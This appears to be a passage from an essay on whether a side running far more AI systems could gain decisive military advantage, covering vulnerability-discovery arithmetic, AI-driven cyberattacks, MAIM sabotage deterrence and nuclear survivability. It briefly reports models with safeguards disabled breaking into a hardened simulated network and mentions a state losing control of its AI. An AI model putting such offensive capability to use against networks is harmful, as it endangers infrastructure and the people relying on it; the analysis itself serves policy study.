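A side that discovered one overwhelming weapon might not need to modernise a whole army. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls such a discovery a "superweapon" and distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, while one with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear their nuclear weapons either. The paper suggests that if only one country had superintelligence, it might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

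Greater numbers help most when a discovery is hard but not too hard. Suppose each system independently has a one in 100,000 chance of making a particular breakthrough in a year. A thousand systems then have a 1% chance between them, and a million are almost certain to succeed. If each system's chance is one in a hundred, both sides will almost certainly make the breakthrough. If it is one in a billion, both will probably fail. (Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, which makes the million less likely to succeed than this suggests.)

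Most breakthroughs would still require a lot of manufacturing. A new kind of missile defence, for example, would need large numbers of sensors and interceptors. Software is the exception, because its owner can copy it as easily as they can copy an AI system. The side with more systems could therefore turn its lead into force most directly in computer networks, where much of the contest is finding flaws before the other side does.

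### How attack and defence scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of invasions and of software flaws, rising investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

The software model starts with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is:

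usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, and neither number can exceed the total, N. If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker can expect 90 usable ones. That number rises to 250 if each side finds 500, then falls to 90 at 900 and to zero at 1,000. When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly helps the attacker. With enough searching, though, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, including most of those the attacker finds.

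Border defence follows the same pattern. A defending army must be large enough to hold the whole line, or an invader can break through the gaps. France did not extend the Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border before the Second World War, and cost was a significant reason. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had spent twice as much.

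Falling AI prices let both sides search harder for software flaws, but in the running example one side also searches a thousand times as hard as the other. The table applies the formula to this example, in which each system finds one flaw in its own side's software and one in the rival's until none are left.

| Flaws in each side's software | Flaws the larger side can use against the smaller | Flaws the smaller side can use against the larger |
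|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0 |
| 10 million | 999,900 | 900 |

The outcome depends on how the number of flaws compares with the number the smaller side can find. If there are only 1,000 flaws, the smaller side can repair them all, and its rival's extra systems achieve nothing. The larger side can attack almost at will, and is completely safe, if there are 100,000.

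The smaller side may do better than the table suggests, because rivals use many of the same programs. It benefits when anyone else, including its rival, fixes a flaw in one. If the larger side wanted to keep a flaw for an attack, it would have to fix its own copy secretly. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender benefits when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Copies of the same model probably would, so the similarity that makes a large team less inventive could also make it a less dangerous attacker.

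Other factors favour the attacker. The defender has to repair flaws as well as find them, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the software in critical infrastructure can go years or decades without repairs. This can happen because the equipment has to run without interruption or because the software's developer has gone out of business. An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has overlooked. New code also brings new flaws, so the defender has to find them faster than programmers add them.

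### What cheap attackers have added so far

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that AI agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run in large numbers. They have not exploited any new kind of weakness, and their tools give the typical attacker no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also easy to notice, although future tools may make them less so.

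So far, large numbers of cheap agents have mostly exploited careless mistakes. They can now find within minutes a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. A side with a thousand capable systems could probably correct most of its own mistakes of this kind, leaving little for a rival's million agents to find.

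Defenders are already repairing software much faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. If he is right, defenders are still on the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve.

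A more capable model can overcome defences that stop a weaker one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, the hardest of which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, broke into this network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A thousand copies of a newer model might therefore get into places that a million copies of an older one could not. The test does not establish this, because repeated failures do not show that the older model's chance of success is zero.

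### Acting before the lead matures

A rival that expects to lose later has a reason to act while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on this, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. A country that races for dominance threatens the others whether it succeeds or loses control of its AI. The others would therefore disable its project, first through covert sabotage and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Since every country can foresee this, none should try to dominate.

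Sabotage suits the weaker side, because stopping a million systems may take far less effort than matching their work. The larger side also has more to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

The rival may find it hard to decide when to act. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a project will lead to its defeat. Sabotage would work 80% of the time now, but only 20% of the time once the danger is certain. A government might reasonably choose either to wait for certainty, which leaves a 24% overall risk of defeat, or to act at once, which lowers the risk to 6% but has a 70% chance of starting an unnecessary confrontation.

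Mateusz considers the same incentive a danger of racing. A country that thinks it will probably win might still strike first, to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible. Mateusz also cites Katzke and Futerman's report *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that the beliefs that make a country want to race, such as the belief that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, also imply a risk of war between great powers. These are criticisms of racing, but they also count against relying on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, because a frightened government could respond to the threat by going to war, even if a calm one would be deterred.

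It is also not obvious when to carry out the threat. The same chips can translate documents one day and do weapons research the next, so counting them does not show what their owner intends. An owner that went from a thousand systems to a million in small steps might never do anything alarming enough to justify an attack on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem and propose inspections, some carried out by AI, to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services.

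The historical evidence for their theory is mixed. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Governments do consider acting early, but neither attack happened, and both rivals went on to build their arsenals.

### Why a nuclear force may hold out

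Lanchester's laws describe battles in which the larger army wears down the smaller, but nuclear deterrence can work even if only a few weapons survive. Suppose a state keeps 100 weapons in separate hiding places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is still 63%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each. The number of separate hiding places matters more than the number of weapons. If all 100 were on five submarines, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each submarine, the chance that any weapons survived would be only about 5%.

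Running more AI systems does little by itself to improve an attacker's odds. A million systems can analyse sensor readings faster than a thousand can, but they can't locate a submarine that no sensor has detected.

New technology could change this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. But the attacker would have to build and deploy the equipment, and its rival might notice in time to respond. The United States tried to build such a missile defence during the Cold War and failed despite heavy investment.

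Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of missiles fired at a ship helps explain why this kind of defence is difficult. If every missile that gets past the interceptors hits its target, the expected number of hits is:

hits = A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of missiles, D is the number of interceptors, and P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile. If P is 50% and there is one interceptor per missile, 50 out of 100 missiles get through, or 500 out of 1,000. Growth on both sides therefore favours the retaliating side, which is the one firing the missiles here.

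The defence does much better if only the defender grows. With ten interceptors per missile, the chance that at least one of 100 missiles gets through is about 9%. A side that had already outgrown its rival might be able to build that many interceptors, though even a 9% chance of losing a city could be enough to deter it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also doubt that a defender could keep adding interceptors indefinitely, because they would start to get in one another's way.

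Nuclear weapons deter only some of what a stronger rival might do. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over stolen data or a lost ally, so a side with subnuclear dominance could still take a great deal from it. Most countries and all companies lack nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely on a nuclear-armed government for protection.
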